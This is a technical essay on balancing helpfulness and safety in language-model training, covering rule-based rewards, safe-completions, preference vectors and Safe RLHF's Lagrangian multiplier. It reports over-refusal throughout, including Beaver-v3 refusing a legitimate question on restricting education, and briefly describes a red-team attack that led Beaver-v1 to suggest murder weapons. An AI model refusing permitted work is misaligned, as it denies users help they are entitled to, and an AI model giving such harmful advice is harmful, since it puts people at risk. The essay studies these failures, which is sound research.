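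OpenAI's rule-based rewards fit the weights instead of setting them by hand. As Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, developers first write a policy that states which requests the assistant should answer and what a good refusal contains. A language model then checks each answer against short statements, such as whether it apologises, judges the user or complies. The total reward is

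R_total = R_helpfulness + Σ wᵢφᵢ,

where φᵢ is mainly the estimated probability that statement i is true, and wᵢ is its weight. For each pair in which the policy ranks answer a above answer b, the fitting loss is

max(0, 1 + R_total(b) − R_total(a)).

The loss reaches zero once answer a leads by at least 1. Suppose the helpfulness model gives the full fireworks answer 2 points and the refusal with alternatives 0, but the policy requires a refusal. The weighted statements must then favour the refusal by at least 3 points for the loss to reach zero. The developers never state how much helpfulness to trade for safety, but the ranking they wrote determines how large the weights must be.

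Mu and colleagues compared this with a single reward model trained on helpfulness data and human safety labels. The safety labels made up about 1 per cent of the training data.

| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6 | 98.1 |
| Human safety labels in one reward model | 100.0 | 84.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 |

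*Per cent, from human evaluations by Mu and colleagues.*

This is close to a test of pooled against separate scoring, but the source of the safety judgements also changed. The human labels needed fixing too. After the first training run on them, the policy refused every safe request in the evaluation because the data contained too few low-ranked refusals of such requests.

The researchers conclude that rule-based rewards strike a better balance, based on an F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two percentages). This score weights the two almost equally, so a developer who cares more about safety might disagree. On the table's figures, the single reward model does better if one percentage point of disallowed content is as bad as about 4.5 points of over-refusal. On 790 unsafe prompts from real users, the policy trained with rule-based rewards produced disallowed content about 4 per cent of the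 time, compared with 0.2 per cent for the policy trained on human labels.

The mixture of prompts still mattered after the weights had been fitted. During reinforcement learning, Mu and colleagues varied the ratio of requests the model should refuse to requests it should answer, and found a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal. Bai and colleagues had also adjusted the prompt mixture with a pooled model, so scoring safety separately hadn't removed the mixture's influence.

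Small changes in a weight can also make training unstable. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a reward for models that read images and text and can ask the user clarifying questions. The reward adds points for safety, helpfulness and brevity, and subtracts points for refusing a harmless request. In early experiments with nearly equal weights on safety and over-refusal, the model oscillated between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests. Making the safety weight much larger fixed this. The jump from the full answer to the flat refusal at a weight of 0.89 suggests one possible cause. Near such a point, a slight change in the scores can reverse the preferred behaviour.

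A developer can't easily predict how a given weight will affect a policy without training one with that weight. Dai and colleagues trained policies with seven fixed weights to compare them with Safe RLHF.

### OpenAI's safe-completions

For GPT-5, OpenAI replaced its earlier refusal training with what Yuan and colleagues call safe-completions. The earlier method rewarded a model for correctly deciding whether to comply or refuse. The new one scores the answer itself:

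r = h × s.

The safety score s is 1 for an answer that fully complies with OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for borderline, less serious violations. The helpfulness score h also ranges from 0 to 1 and follows OpenAI's broad definition, which counts indirect help as well as doing the task. A definite violation gets no reward even if the answer is helpful, and a safe but flat refusal gets little.

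OpenAI also changed the preceding stage, in which the model learns from example answers. The model learned to choose between a direct answer, a safe general answer, and a refusal that redirects the user, rather than only between complying and refusing. The policy on illicit behaviour previously depended on whether the user was seeking instructions for wrongdoing, and now depends on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. For example, the model may now give general information about how car thieves work, but it should still refuse a user who announces an intention to cause harm.

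Yuan and colleagues tested the change on two models that resembled OpenAI's o4-mini and differed only in their safety training. Three to five reviewers compared the models' answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. The reviewers rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87 per cent for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30 per cent, and the rest were ties.

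GPT-5 did slightly better still against o3. Of its answers, 90 per cent were rated safe, compared with 85 per cent of o3's, and it won 56 per cent of the helpfulness comparisons while o3 won 32 per cent. This is weaker evidence about the training method, because GPT-5 was also a more capable model with different training data. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's.

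### The product or the definition of helpfulness

The controlled experiment shows that the full method worked better than refusal training. It doesn't show how much multiplying the two scores contributed, because the example answers, the grading of safety, the definition of helpfulness and the combination rule all changed together.

Multiplying the scores probably contributed little on openly malicious prompts. The acceptable answers to such a prompt are mostly refusals, all with safety scores close to 1. When s is the same for every answer, h × s and h + k·s both rank the answers by helpfulness alone. A preference for informative refusals over flat ones must then come from the definition of helpfulness or from the example answers. In OpenAI's automated evaluation, helpfulness rose most on these prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale.

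Part of that gain follows from the scale, on which a flat refusal scores 1, safety education 2 and concrete alternatives 3. The human reviews are better evidence, because the reviewers judged helpfulness for themselves and still preferred the new model.

Either change could affect the result for the fireworks request. In the table, the refusal with alternatives has a helpfulness score of 0.4 and loses to the partial answer under the product. If a more generous view of indirect help raised that score to 0.7, its reward would rise to 0.70 and it would win. It would also win under a sum with a weight of 1, by 1.7 to 1.5. If only direct help counted and its helpfulness score fell to 0.1, it would tie with the flat refusal, and the reward would no longer favor offering alternatives over refusing flatly. GPT-5's actual reply resembled the refusal with alternatives, which fits a generous definition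 of helpfulness.

Multiplying the scores matters more when helpful answers vary in safety, as they do on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear. A product penalises an unsafe answer more heavily if it is very helpful than if it is useless, which a sum doesn't do. The controlled experiment found better safety on these prompts, but grading the answer's safety instead of the user's apparent intent could have produced the same improvement with a sum.

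Training four models with the same example answers would help settle this, one for each pairing of a sum or a product with the narrow or the wide definition of helpfulness. Yuan and colleagues don't report such an experiment. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on more constructive safe answers, and its own steering method is meant to make refusals more informative without changing which requests a model refuses. If that works well, developers could get some of the benefit of safe-completions without a new combination rule.

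### Setting the weights after training

All of these rules fix the trade-off before or during training. Sparrow's developers suggested keeping it adjustable after training, and Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do so in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*. They fine-tune four copies of a language model on comparison labels from PKU-SafeRLHF. One copy learns to be helpful, and another learns to be unhelpful from the same labels reversed. The other two learn to be harmless and harmful.

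Subtracting the unhelpful model's parameters from the helpful model's gives a helpfulness vector, φ_H, and the other pair gives a harmlessness vector, φ_S. The final model has the parameters

θ = θ_base + η_H φ_H + η_S φ_S.

Changing the weights η_H and η_S takes seconds and needs no retraining. Varying each weight between −1 and 1 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model changed the helpfulness and harmlessness scores smoothly.

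With both weights at 1, the model refused 10.1 per cent of a set of harmless factual questions, compared with 21.2 per cent for Safe RLHF. GPT-4o rated it slightly more helpful than the Safe RLHF model (6.09 against 5.94) but less harmless (8.04 against 8.44). The lower refusal rate may therefore partly reflect a different balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

These weights are also harder to interpret than the weight in a sum of scores, because they multiply changes in parameters. Liang and colleagues chose the value of 1 by trying several values on a validation set, and they consider finding the best weights an open problem. They first built their vectors with direct preference optimization, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. When they used reinforcement learning instead, again on the 8-billion-parameter model, refusals of harmless questions rose from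 10.1 to 69.8 per cent.

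## How Safe RLHF trains under a safety constraint

Under Safe RLHF, the developer sets a limit on harm, and the training algorithm adjusts the weight between helpfulness and safety until the policy meets that limit. A developer who uses a fixed weighted sum has to choose the weight before knowing how it will affect the policy.

Mathematicians call this constrained optimisation, which means making one quantity as large as possible while keeping another within a bound. Here the first quantity is the average of the reward model's helpfulness score R. The second is the average of the cost model's harmfulness score C, and its bound is the safety threshold t, the highest expected cost that the developer allows:

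maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ t.

Both averages run over the training prompts x and the answers y that the policy gives to them.

### From every answer to the average answer

Dai and colleagues first stated the constraint as C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every answer y the policy could give. They then replaced it with a limit on the average of C, because guaranteeing safety for all possible answers "is not straightforward using RL methods".

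Safe RLHF doesn't elaborate on why a condition on every possible answer is hard to impose, but one reason is that a language model gives some probability, however tiny, to almost any string of words, so hardly any policy could satisfy the condition. Reinforcement learning also works from samples, and a few answers per prompt give little information about the rest. The algorithm can estimate an average cost from the same samples as the average reward, because the two have the same form.

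The four fireworks answers from the first table show the effect of this change. Their helpfulness scores stay the same, and reversing the signs of their safety scores gives their costs: 3 for the full answer, −0.5 for the partial answer, −1 for the refusal with alternatives and −1.5 for the flat refusal. If only these scores mattered, the strict condition would rule out the full answer, and the best policy would always give the partial one. With a limit of 0 on the average cost instead, the best policy would give the full answer one time in seven and the partial answer the rest of the time, because six partial answers at −0.5 offset one full answer at 3.

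Dai and colleagues describe the threshold as a way to control the probability of harmful answers. In the example, lowering the threshold from 0 to −0.25 would halve the full answer's share, to one in fourteen. This control is indirect because the share also depends on how far below zero the safe answers score.

### From a limit to a penalty

The Lagrangian method, a standard tool for constrained problems, turns the limit into a penalty:

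min over policies, max over λ ≥ 0, of −E[R] + λ · (E[C] − t).

The multiplier λ is the weight on cost. If a policy's average cost exceeds t, the bracket is positive and increasing λ makes the penalty arbitrarily large, so that policy can't be the minimum. If the average cost is below t, the bracket is negative, so the maximum is at λ = 0, where the penalty vanishes and only the reward remains. An exact solution would therefore be the most helpful policy whose average cost stays within the limit.

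A real training run can't use an infinite λ, so the algorithm alternates between small changes to the policy and small changes to λ. At each step the policy trains on R − λC, a weighted sum in which one unit of C cancels λ units of R. Unlike the weights in the combination rules above, λ changes during training.

### One training step

At each step, the policy writes two answers to every prompt in a batch. The reward model and the cost model then score each finished answer. Dai and colleagues update the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that makes better-than-expected answers more likely but limits how much one update can change the policy.

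The signal for this update is (R − λC)/(1 + λ). Dividing by 1 + λ makes the weights on reward R and cost C add up to one, which keeps the signal from growing with λ. At λ = 1, reward and cost each count for half, and at λ = 4, cost counts for 80 per cent.

The KL penalty enters twice, once as a deduction from the reward and once as an addition to the cost. This looks like double counting, but it works out neatly. The combined signal contains 1 + λ copies of the penalty, and the division leaves exactly one:

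(R − λC) / (1 + λ) − β · log(π / π_ref).

The pull towards the reference model is therefore equally strong at every value of λ. Another loss term trains the policy to keep reproducing the example answers from its earlier fine-tuning.

After the policy update comes the multiplier. The algorithm keeps a moving average c̄ of recent costs and compares it with the threshold:

ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · (c̄ − t).

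λ rises when the average cost of recent answers exceeds the limit and falls when it is below the limit. The learning rate α sets how fast λ changes. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the guide to a software library for safe reinforcement learning, gives a more common version that adds a multiple of c̄ − t to λ itself and keeps λ from going below zero.

The logarithm keeps λ above zero, so cost always has some weight. It also makes λ change faster when λ is large, so λ rises faster than it falls. With α at 0.01, λ takes about 50 steps to double from 1 to 2 if the average cost stays one point above the limit, and about 100 steps to halve from 1 to 0.5 if the average stays one point below it.

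The table shows three steps with invented numbers. The threshold is 0. α is set to 1, far higher than in the real training runs, to make the changes visible. The signals are for two of the fireworks answers and exclude the KL penalty.

| Step | λ during the step | Signal, full answer | Signal, partial answer | Average cost | λ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | **1.17** | 0.92 | +2.0 | 0.30 |
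| 2 | 0.30 | 0.85 | **0.89** | +1.0 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.57 | **0.86** | −1.0 | 0.27 |

*Invented numbers. The higher signal in each step is in bold.*

In the first step λ is too low, and the policy learns to prefer the full answer. The average cost is over the limit, so λ rises, and in the second step the partial answer scores narrowly higher. By the third step the average cost has fallen below the limit, and λ drops to 0.27. The two answers tie at a λ of about 0.29, so the full answer would score slightly higher again in a fourth step. A smaller learning rate makes these swings slower and smaller, but it keeps the policy over the limit for longer at the start.

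### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, partly because it gave both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompts, so there were many differing answers to compare. The three rounds of Safe RLHF produced policies called Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3.

Researchers found some of the prompts by attacking the policy, which is called red-teaming. These made up 464 of about 4,900 prompts in the second round and 636 of about 5,550 in the third. One kind of successful attack got the policy to refuse and give harmful advice in the same answer. When asked for the ideal murder weapon, Beaver-v1 refused, recommended a small concealed knife or a semi-automatic gun, and then refused again.

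On a set of evaluation prompts, the share of answers that annotators flagged as harmful fell from 53.08 per cent for Alpaca-7B to 2.45 per cent for Beaver-v3. The prompts came from the 14 harm categories, public safety datasets and the red-teaming, so these figures don't measure how often either model gives harmful answers in ordinary use.

People and GPT-4 also compared the models' answers in pairs, and the researchers converted the results into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. An Elo score is a Bradley-Terry score in different units, so the gap between two models' scores implies a win rate.

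| Judge | Helpfulness gain | Implied win rate | Harmlessness gain | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +364 | 89% | +238 | 80% |
| GPT-4 | +245 | 80% | +268 | 82% |

*Elo gains of Beaver-v3 over Alpaca-7B, from Dai and colleagues. The win rates assume the usual chess scale.*

Gains in both helpfulness and safety are compatible with a trade-off between them because Alpaca-7B was a weak starting point. A model far from the best achievable combination of the two can improve on both before it has to give up either. These figures show that the method works on such a model, but they provide little evidence of how it balances the two once improving one means giving up some of the other.

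### Against a single preference and fixed weights

The comparisons with other training methods give more direct evidence about the constraint. In one, the researchers trained a model with ordinary RLHF on the annotators' single overall preferences between first-round answers. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF. As in the group's other comparisons of this kind, both the labels and the algorithm changed, so the difference may or may not be due to the constraint.

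In a second comparison, Dai and colleagues kept the separate reward and cost models but replaced the changing multiplier with a fixed weight ν, so the policy trained on R − νC. They tried seven values of ν.

| Fixed weight ν | Share of the signal on cost | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | Too much weight on helpfulness |
| 0.5 | 33% | Too much weight on helpfulness |
| 1 | 50% | Improves on both, but less than Safe RLHF |
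| 2 | 67% | Improves on both, but less than Safe RLHF |
| 5 | 83% | Too much weight on harmlessness |
| 10 | 91% | Too much weight on harmlessness |
| 100 | 99% | Too much weight on harmlessness |

*The share is ν / (1 + ν).*

All seven did worse than Safe RLHF. The researchers attribute the difference to Safe RLHF's multiplier, which falls once the policy is safe enough, so training does not push harmlessness further than necessary.

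That explanation may be right, but the experiment only weakly supports it. The grid has no weights between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5, where a good one would most likely be. The paper reports no repeated runs, so a reader can't tell how much of the gap is due to chance. The win rates probably come from GPT-4's judgments, although the paper doesn't name the judge for this comparison.

The fixed-weight runs may also have differed in scale, because their formula does not divide by 1 + ν. If the researchers trained with it as written and left β unchanged, the KL penalty was relatively weaker in all of these runs, with half its usual strength at a weight of 1, a third at 2 and about a hundredth at 100. Policies under a weak KL penalty tend to drift into answers that the reward and cost models score wrongly. Some of the fixed weights' disadvantage would then come from the missing division, which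 a developer could fix without a moving multiplier.

I think a fairer test would divide the fixed-weight signal in the same way, try perhaps ten weights between 0.5 and 5 as well as the average value of λ from the Safe RLHF run, and repeat each run a few times. If the average λ did as well as the moving multiplier, the benefit of Safe RLHF would be finding a good weight automatically. That would still be useful, since testing each fixed weight requires a full training run.

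### The settings that people chose

Dai and colleagues write that their method automatically adjusts the trade-off between helpfulness and safety, given predefined thresholds. Several of the numbers that control this adjustment changed between rounds.

| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety threshold t | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting value of λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Learning rate of λ | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
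| KL coefficient β | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weight on reproducing example answers | 8 | 2 | 1 |

*From Dai and colleagues.*

The threshold is the most important of these, and the paper gives no reason for lowering it. If the cost reflected only the annotators' safety labels, an answer with a cost of 0 would split the annotators evenly, while about 5 per cent of them would call an answer with a cost of −3 unsafe. The lower threshold is therefore far stricter. It is hard to say how much stricter, because the researchers also trained a new cost model in each round, and a cost of −3 may not mean the same thing from one model to the next.

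A strict threshold can itself encourage over-refusal. None of the four fireworks answers has a cost as low as −3, so under the later setting even the safe partial answer would count against the limit. The flat refusal would count against it least. The policy could give the partial answer and still meet the limit only if its answers to other prompts brought the average cost down.

The mixture of prompts therefore also matters. Between 27 and 30 per cent of the prompts in each round were unrelated to safety, and answers to them presumably have low costs. Adding more such prompts would lower the average cost and leave more room for risky answers elsewhere at the same threshold. Prompt mixtures had a similar influence in Anthropic's pooled training and OpenAI's rule-based rewards, and constraining the average cost doesn't remove it.

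The starting value and learning rate of λ influence a good part of the training, since the published curve for the first round covers only about 300 steps. They would matter little in a very long run. If the average cost stayed one point over the limit, λ would take about 50 steps to double in the first round, 25 in the second and 13 in the third. OmniSafe notes that developers often have to set the starting value by hand.

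Dai and colleagues also chose the final policies themselves. Because a policy can learn to exploit errors in the reward and cost models, they compared versions from different points in the same run and picked one that had trained enough but not too much. They based this choice on a small human evaluation and on scores from the reward and cost models trained on all three rounds. They used the same procedure for every method, which keeps the comparison fair, but it means that somebody looked at helpfulness and harmlessness together and decided which balance was best. They are fairly open about this kind of judgement, and count it as an advantage that Safe RLHF "allows a subjective adjustment during training".

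### Over-refusal was not measured

The researchers wanted a model that was "helpful, safe, and willing to respond", but they report no over-refusal rate. The gain in helpfulness is somewhat reassuring, since a model that refused most requests would be unlikely to win 89 per cent of comparisons. But an average helpfulness score can stay level while over-refusal rises, as happened with Llama 2, whose refusals of alarming-looking but harmless prompts nearly doubled.

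The paper's own examples give some cause for concern that Beaver-v3 may refuse legitimate questions. It shows five red-teaming prompts, each with an earlier policy's harmful answer and Beaver-v3's refusal. Most of the refusals seem right, such as declining to write a program that judges government officials by race. But another prompt asks for the advantages of restricting access to education, which a history student or a debater could easily ask for good reasons. Beaver-v2 listed some, which the researchers counted as a successful attack. Beaver-v3 replied that it couldn't explain them because restricting education violates basic principles.

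The Safe RLHF model that Liang and colleagues tested refused about a fifth of their harmless factual questions, but without the refusal rate before training, we can't tell how much of this came from Safe RLHF. *PolicyAlign* (2026) reports rates before and after training for other methods. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model complied with 94.4 per cent of XSTest's harmless prompts before safety training, and with 81.6 per cent after fine-tuning on example answers. Running the same test on Alpaca-7B and the three Beaver models would take little compute.

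### Later reruns

The objective has become standard. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to test a new algorithm and takes the scores from the released Beaver reward and cost models. Other researchers have trained new models with Safe RLHF, mostly as a baseline for their own methods. They had no particular reason to tune it well, so a good result for Safe RLHF in these papers is more convincing than a bad one.

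Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, trained Qwen2.5-3B, a newer and smaller model, with the original paper's hyperparameters and three random seeds. The share of safe answers rose from 55 to 93 per cent, with almost no variation between seeds. The trained policy also seems to have earned a higher helpfulness reward than the starting model on about nine prompts in ten, judging from how the safe answers divide between prompts where its reward was higher and those where it was lower.

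Both results come from the same reward and cost models that trained the policy, so they mainly show that the algorithm optimised those models' scores. The 55 per cent is especially doubtful because the paper describes training the cost model on comparisons alone, which would leave its zero point arbitrary, and the starting model's average cost was about 0. When Dai and colleagues trained a cost model that way, the sign of its scores matched the annotators' safety labels only 55.4 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing.

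The better evidence comes from HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. GPT-4o-mini judged the Safe RLHF policy's answer less harmful than the starting model's in 68.1 per cent of cases and more harmful in 11.5 per cent, with ties in the rest. The safety improvement therefore carries over to another model, other prompts and another judge. This test didn't measure helpfulness or over-refusal.

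They set the threshold at −10 so that Safe RLHF would have to improve on the starting model by as much as their own method did. Across the two papers, the limits were 0, −3 and −10, and none was derived from a level of harm that someone considered acceptable.

In the small language-model test by Li and colleagues, Safe RLHF also won most comparisons on both criteria. Its average cost ended at −2.97, so close to −3 that the researchers probably kept the original paper's later threshold and the multiplier held the policy at that limit.

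Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, report a less favourable result on two models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. Scored with the released Beaver models, Safe RLHF made them safer than ordinary fine-tuning did but somewhat less helpful, whereas the original study found gains on both criteria. This may be because the newer models had already learned to follow instructions well, which left fewer easy gains than with Alpaca-7B. Poor tuning of Safe RLHF could also explain the result, since the paper proposes a competing method, which did better on both criteria.

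Critics object more to the procedure than to its results. In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) call constrained RLHF expensive and often unstable. They report that a method that trains directly on comparisons achieves higher rewards under the same constraint. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, object to the extra networks and training stages. The original Safe RLHF project spent about $70,000 on annotation and $120,000 on computing equipment for a model with 7 billion parameters. A large developer could easily afford that, but instability would be a more serious problem because it makes each run less predictable.

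Li and colleagues' robot simulations provide the clearest test of the multiplier itself. They covered six tasks, each with its own cost limit. The average cost ended within 5 per cent of the limit in all six when the algorithm received the true costs. When it had to learn the costs, as Safe RLHF does, the true cost ended above the limit in five tasks, by up to 35 per cent. The multiplier can keep a policy close to a limit, but it applies that limit to the cost model's estimates, which can differ from the true cost.

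## Whether a safety threshold differs from a fixed weight

Safe RLHF trains the policy at every step on reward minus λ times cost, which is an ordinary weighted sum once λ stops changing. If the finished policy is the best one for the final λ, the developer could have used that weight from the start. The developer would then still be deciding how much helpfulness to give up for safety, but by choosing a threshold instead of a weight.

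### The relocation argument

The argument concerns the constrained objective with its KL penalty:

maximise E[R] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[C] ≤ t.

One premise is that the objective is strictly concave, so only one policy maximizes it. If a developer blends two different policies by using each for half of the answers, the blend's average reward and cost are halfway between those of the two policies. Its KL penalty is lower than the average of theirs, so the blend scores higher on the objective than the two policies do on average.

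The other premise is strict feasibility, which means that at least one policy has an average cost strictly below t. Huang and colleagues use a standard theorem to show that these premises rule out a duality gap. The best value attainable within the limit therefore equals the minimum of the dual function, which depends only on λ.

A more elementary route leads to the same place. For any fixed λ, the best policy is

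π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp((R(x, y) − λC(x, y)) / β) / Z_λ(x),

where Z_λ(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. As λ rises, this policy's average cost falls smoothly. If the policy exceeds the limit at λ = 0 and some other policy gets below it, there is a value λ* at which the average cost is exactly t.

If another policy met the limit and had a higher reward after the KL penalty, it would also do better than π_λ* on R − λ*C after the penalty, because its average cost would be no higher. But π_λ* maximizes that objective, so this is impossible. Therefore π_λ* is the constrained optimum.

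With the prompts, scoring models, reference model and β fixed, every threshold that restricts the policy therefore corresponds to a weight. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, describe λ* as a shadow price for harmfulness. It is the rate at which the best attainable value of the objective falls as the limit tightens.

### Three answers and two thresholds

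Suppose a prompt has three possible answers: a refusal with a reward of 0 and a cost of −2, a cautious answer with a reward of 1 and a cost of −1, and a full answer with a reward of 3 and a cost of 2. The reference model gives each a third of the time, and β is 1. The formula then gives the three answers probabilities in the ratio

e^(2λ) : e^(1+λ) : e^(3−2λ).

For a threshold of 0, the cost of the full answers has to cancel the negative costs of the others, so 2e^(3−2λ) = 2e^(2λ) + e^(1+λ), which gives a λ of about 0.61. For a threshold of −1, the condition simplifies to e^(2λ) = 3e^(3−2λ), so λ = (3 + ln 3)/4, or about 1.02.

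| Threshold | λ* | Refusal | Cautious answer | Full answer | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4% | 11% | 84% | 2.65 | 1.49 |
| 0 | 0.61 | 24% | 35% | 41% | 1.59 | 0 |
| −1 | 1.02 | 43% | 42% | 14% | 0.86 | −1 |

*Invented scores. Shares are rounded.*

Setting a limit of 0 produces the same policy as training on R − 0.61C. Tightening the limit by 0.1 lowers the best attainable objective by about 0.06 near a limit of 0 and by about 0.10 near a limit of −1. A developer who moves the limit from 0 to −1 therefore increases the weight on harm by about two-thirds, perhaps without knowing it, much as the mixture of labels sets an unstated weight in a pooled reward model.

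Strict feasibility matters because some thresholds correspond to no finite weight. For example, only a policy that always refuses can meet a threshold of −2, but every finite weight leaves the other two answers some probability.

### Finding the weight before training

Huang and colleagues turned the argument into a training method. Written in terms of cost, their dual function is

D(λ) = β · E_x[ln E_ref exp((R − λC) / β)] + λt,

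where E_ref averages over the reference model's answers to a prompt. The function is convex, and its slope is t minus the average cost of π_λ, so its lowest point is where the average cost equals the threshold. A developer can compute it before any training by scoring a batch of the reference model's answers once. The first stage finds λ* in this way, and the second trains the policy once on R − λ*C. Their constraint is a margin over the reference model, which changes only the constant.

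The paper has two versions of the method. MoCAN uses existing scoring models to relabel pairs of answers according to the combined score, then fine-tunes the policy on those labels with direct preference optimization. PECAN needs no scoring models. It trains one policy on helpfulness labels and another on safety labels, then infers each answer's scores from how far the two policies' probabilities have moved from the reference model's. PECAN did slightly worse, which the researchers attribute mainly to inaccuracies in those two policies.

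They estimated λ* from 1,000 prompts with 128 answers each. About 600 prompts were enough for a stable estimate, but with fewer than about 100 answers per prompt, λ* tended to come out too high, which would make the policy overcautious. Larger values of λ made the trained policies safer and less helpful, as the argument implies. With GPT-4-turbo as judge, MoCAN's policies were safer at any given level of helpfulness than those of the other methods tested, including the released first-round Safe RLHF model. MoCAN and Safe RLHF both started from Alpaca-7B, so in this comparison a well-chosen fixed weight did at least as well as a moving multiplier.

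The experiment also tests the argument's most doubtful premise. The objective is concave over all probability distributions, but a neural network can represent only some of them, and averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their behaviour. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) object in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* that a real network may be unable to reach the closed-form optimum. If that mattered a great deal, the dual function's predictions would have missed the safety of the trained policies by a wide margin, and they did not. But the experiment covered only one 7-billion-parameter model and one constraint.

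Chittepu and colleagues' method, LARA, turns a safety threshold into a weight without training the language model. It finds this weight, λ*, by binary search on a small set of prompts. The model then writes several answers to each user prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest R − λ*C. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, λ* was 0.6. Smaller weights failed to meet the threshold, and larger ones met it but reduced helpfulness more than necessary. The developer could inspect both the threshold and the weight before release.

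When GPT-4o-mini, an outside judge, rated the selected answers, however, helpfulness and harmlessness stayed about the same at weights of 0, 0.6 and 2.0. The researchers attribute this to the judge's tendency to merge the two qualities, since its ratings of them had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver models. That is plausible, but the selection may also have exploited differences in cost that mean little outside the cost model. The researchers also trained the cost model on comparisons alone, so their limit represents an arbitrary level of safety.

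### Without the KL penalty

If β is zero, the correspondence fails. In the three-answer example with a threshold of 0, the most helpful policy within the limit gives the full answer a third of the time and the cautious answer otherwise, for an average reward of 1.67. At the corresponding weight of 2/3, the full and cautious answers tie, because 3 − (2/3) × 2 and 1 + 2/3 are both about 1.67. Every mixture of the two therefore scores the same, including a policy that always gives the full answer and has an average cost of 2. The full answer scores highest at a slightly lower weight and the cautious answer at a slightly higher one, so no weight singles out the mixture that the threshold requires.

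In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), Szepesvári makes this point about reinforcement learning in general. A problem with a single reward always has an optimal policy that never randomises, whereas a constrained problem may require randomising. The constrained optimum maximises the combined reward at λ*, but so do infinitely many other policies, and most of them may break the limit or earn less reward than the limit allows. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy wins the same amount on average, but only playing all three equally often leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) likewise concludes that a class of goals that includes constrained problems cannot be expressed as one fixed reward.

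The KL penalty removes the tie, since it makes the best policy for each weight unique. But a weak penalty leaves something close to a tie. In the three-answer example with β at 1, setting the weight 0.05 too low raises the average cost from 0 to 0.15. With β at 0.1, the same error raises it to 1.10. The equivalence still holds exactly, but a developer who sets the weight by hand needs to set it very precisely, while an algorithm that measures the average cost can adjust the weight to correct the error.

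Real training is probably less sensitive to the weight than this example suggests. The preferred response changes at a different weight for each prompt, so over thousands of prompts the average trade-off between helpfulness and safety should shift fairly gradually as the weight rises.

### What stays fixed when the prompts or models change

The correspondence between thresholds and weights holds only for a particular set of prompts and models. If the prompts or models change, λ* changes too, and fixing the threshold gives a different result from fixing the weight.

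Suppose a new reward model doubles every score, so that the three rewards become 0, 2 and 6. Retraining could easily do this, because the scale is arbitrary. With a threshold of 0, λ* rises from 0.61 to 1.33 and the average cost stays at 0. With a fixed weight of 0.61, the average cost rises to 1.60, because doubling the rewards halves the weight of safety relative to helpfulness.

A different mix of prompts can favour the fixed weight. Suppose half of the prompts are harmless ones on which every answer has a cost of −1. Under a threshold of 0, the average cost on the risky prompt can then rise to 1, so λ* falls to about 0.26 and the policy gives the full answer 70 per cent of the time instead of 41 per cent. Under the fixed weight, the policy's answers to the risky prompt stay the same. The threshold still limits the average cost, but the assistant becomes much less cautious on the risky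 prompt.

Unlike a fixed weight, a threshold also needs scores with a meaningful zero. Each prompt's scores contain an arbitrary constant, which cancels out when responses to the same prompt are compared by their weighted sums.

On balance, a threshold is easier to justify. With a cost model trained on safety labels, a limit corresponds at least roughly to what annotators consider unsafe, whereas a weight converts between two scales that have no common unit. But the threshold is meaningful only if the training prompts resemble those in use. For cases where they may not, Chittepu and colleagues suggest estimating λ* on many random resamples of the prompts and using a value near the top of the resulting range. They have no theoretical guarantee for this, and it wouldn't help if an important kind of prompt were missing.

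### Why seven fixed weights lost

Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights, and all of them did worse than Safe RLHF. This is odd if each threshold corresponds to a weight. The weights were widely spaced, which may explain why none produced the same balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, but it does not explain why the moderate weights, 1 and 2, apparently did worse on both.

A policy that is optimal for a fixed weight cannot do worse on both average reward and average cost than another policy that stays equally close to the reference model. If it did, the other policy would score higher on the objective that the first one maximises. So if a fixed-weight policy was judged worse on both, at least one of three things must have happened: the policies moved different distances from the reference model, the judge measured something other than the reward and cost scores, or training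 stopped short of the optimum.

The KL penalty differed in strength, but less than it might seem. Dai and colleagues put half of the penalty into the reward and half into the cost, so its strength relative to the reward is β(1 + λ)/2, half of what it would be with a full β in both. This equals the ordinary RLHF penalty when λ is 1 and is 1.5 times as strong when λ is 2. If the fixed-weight runs used the ordinary penalty, the difference in strength explains little at these two weights.

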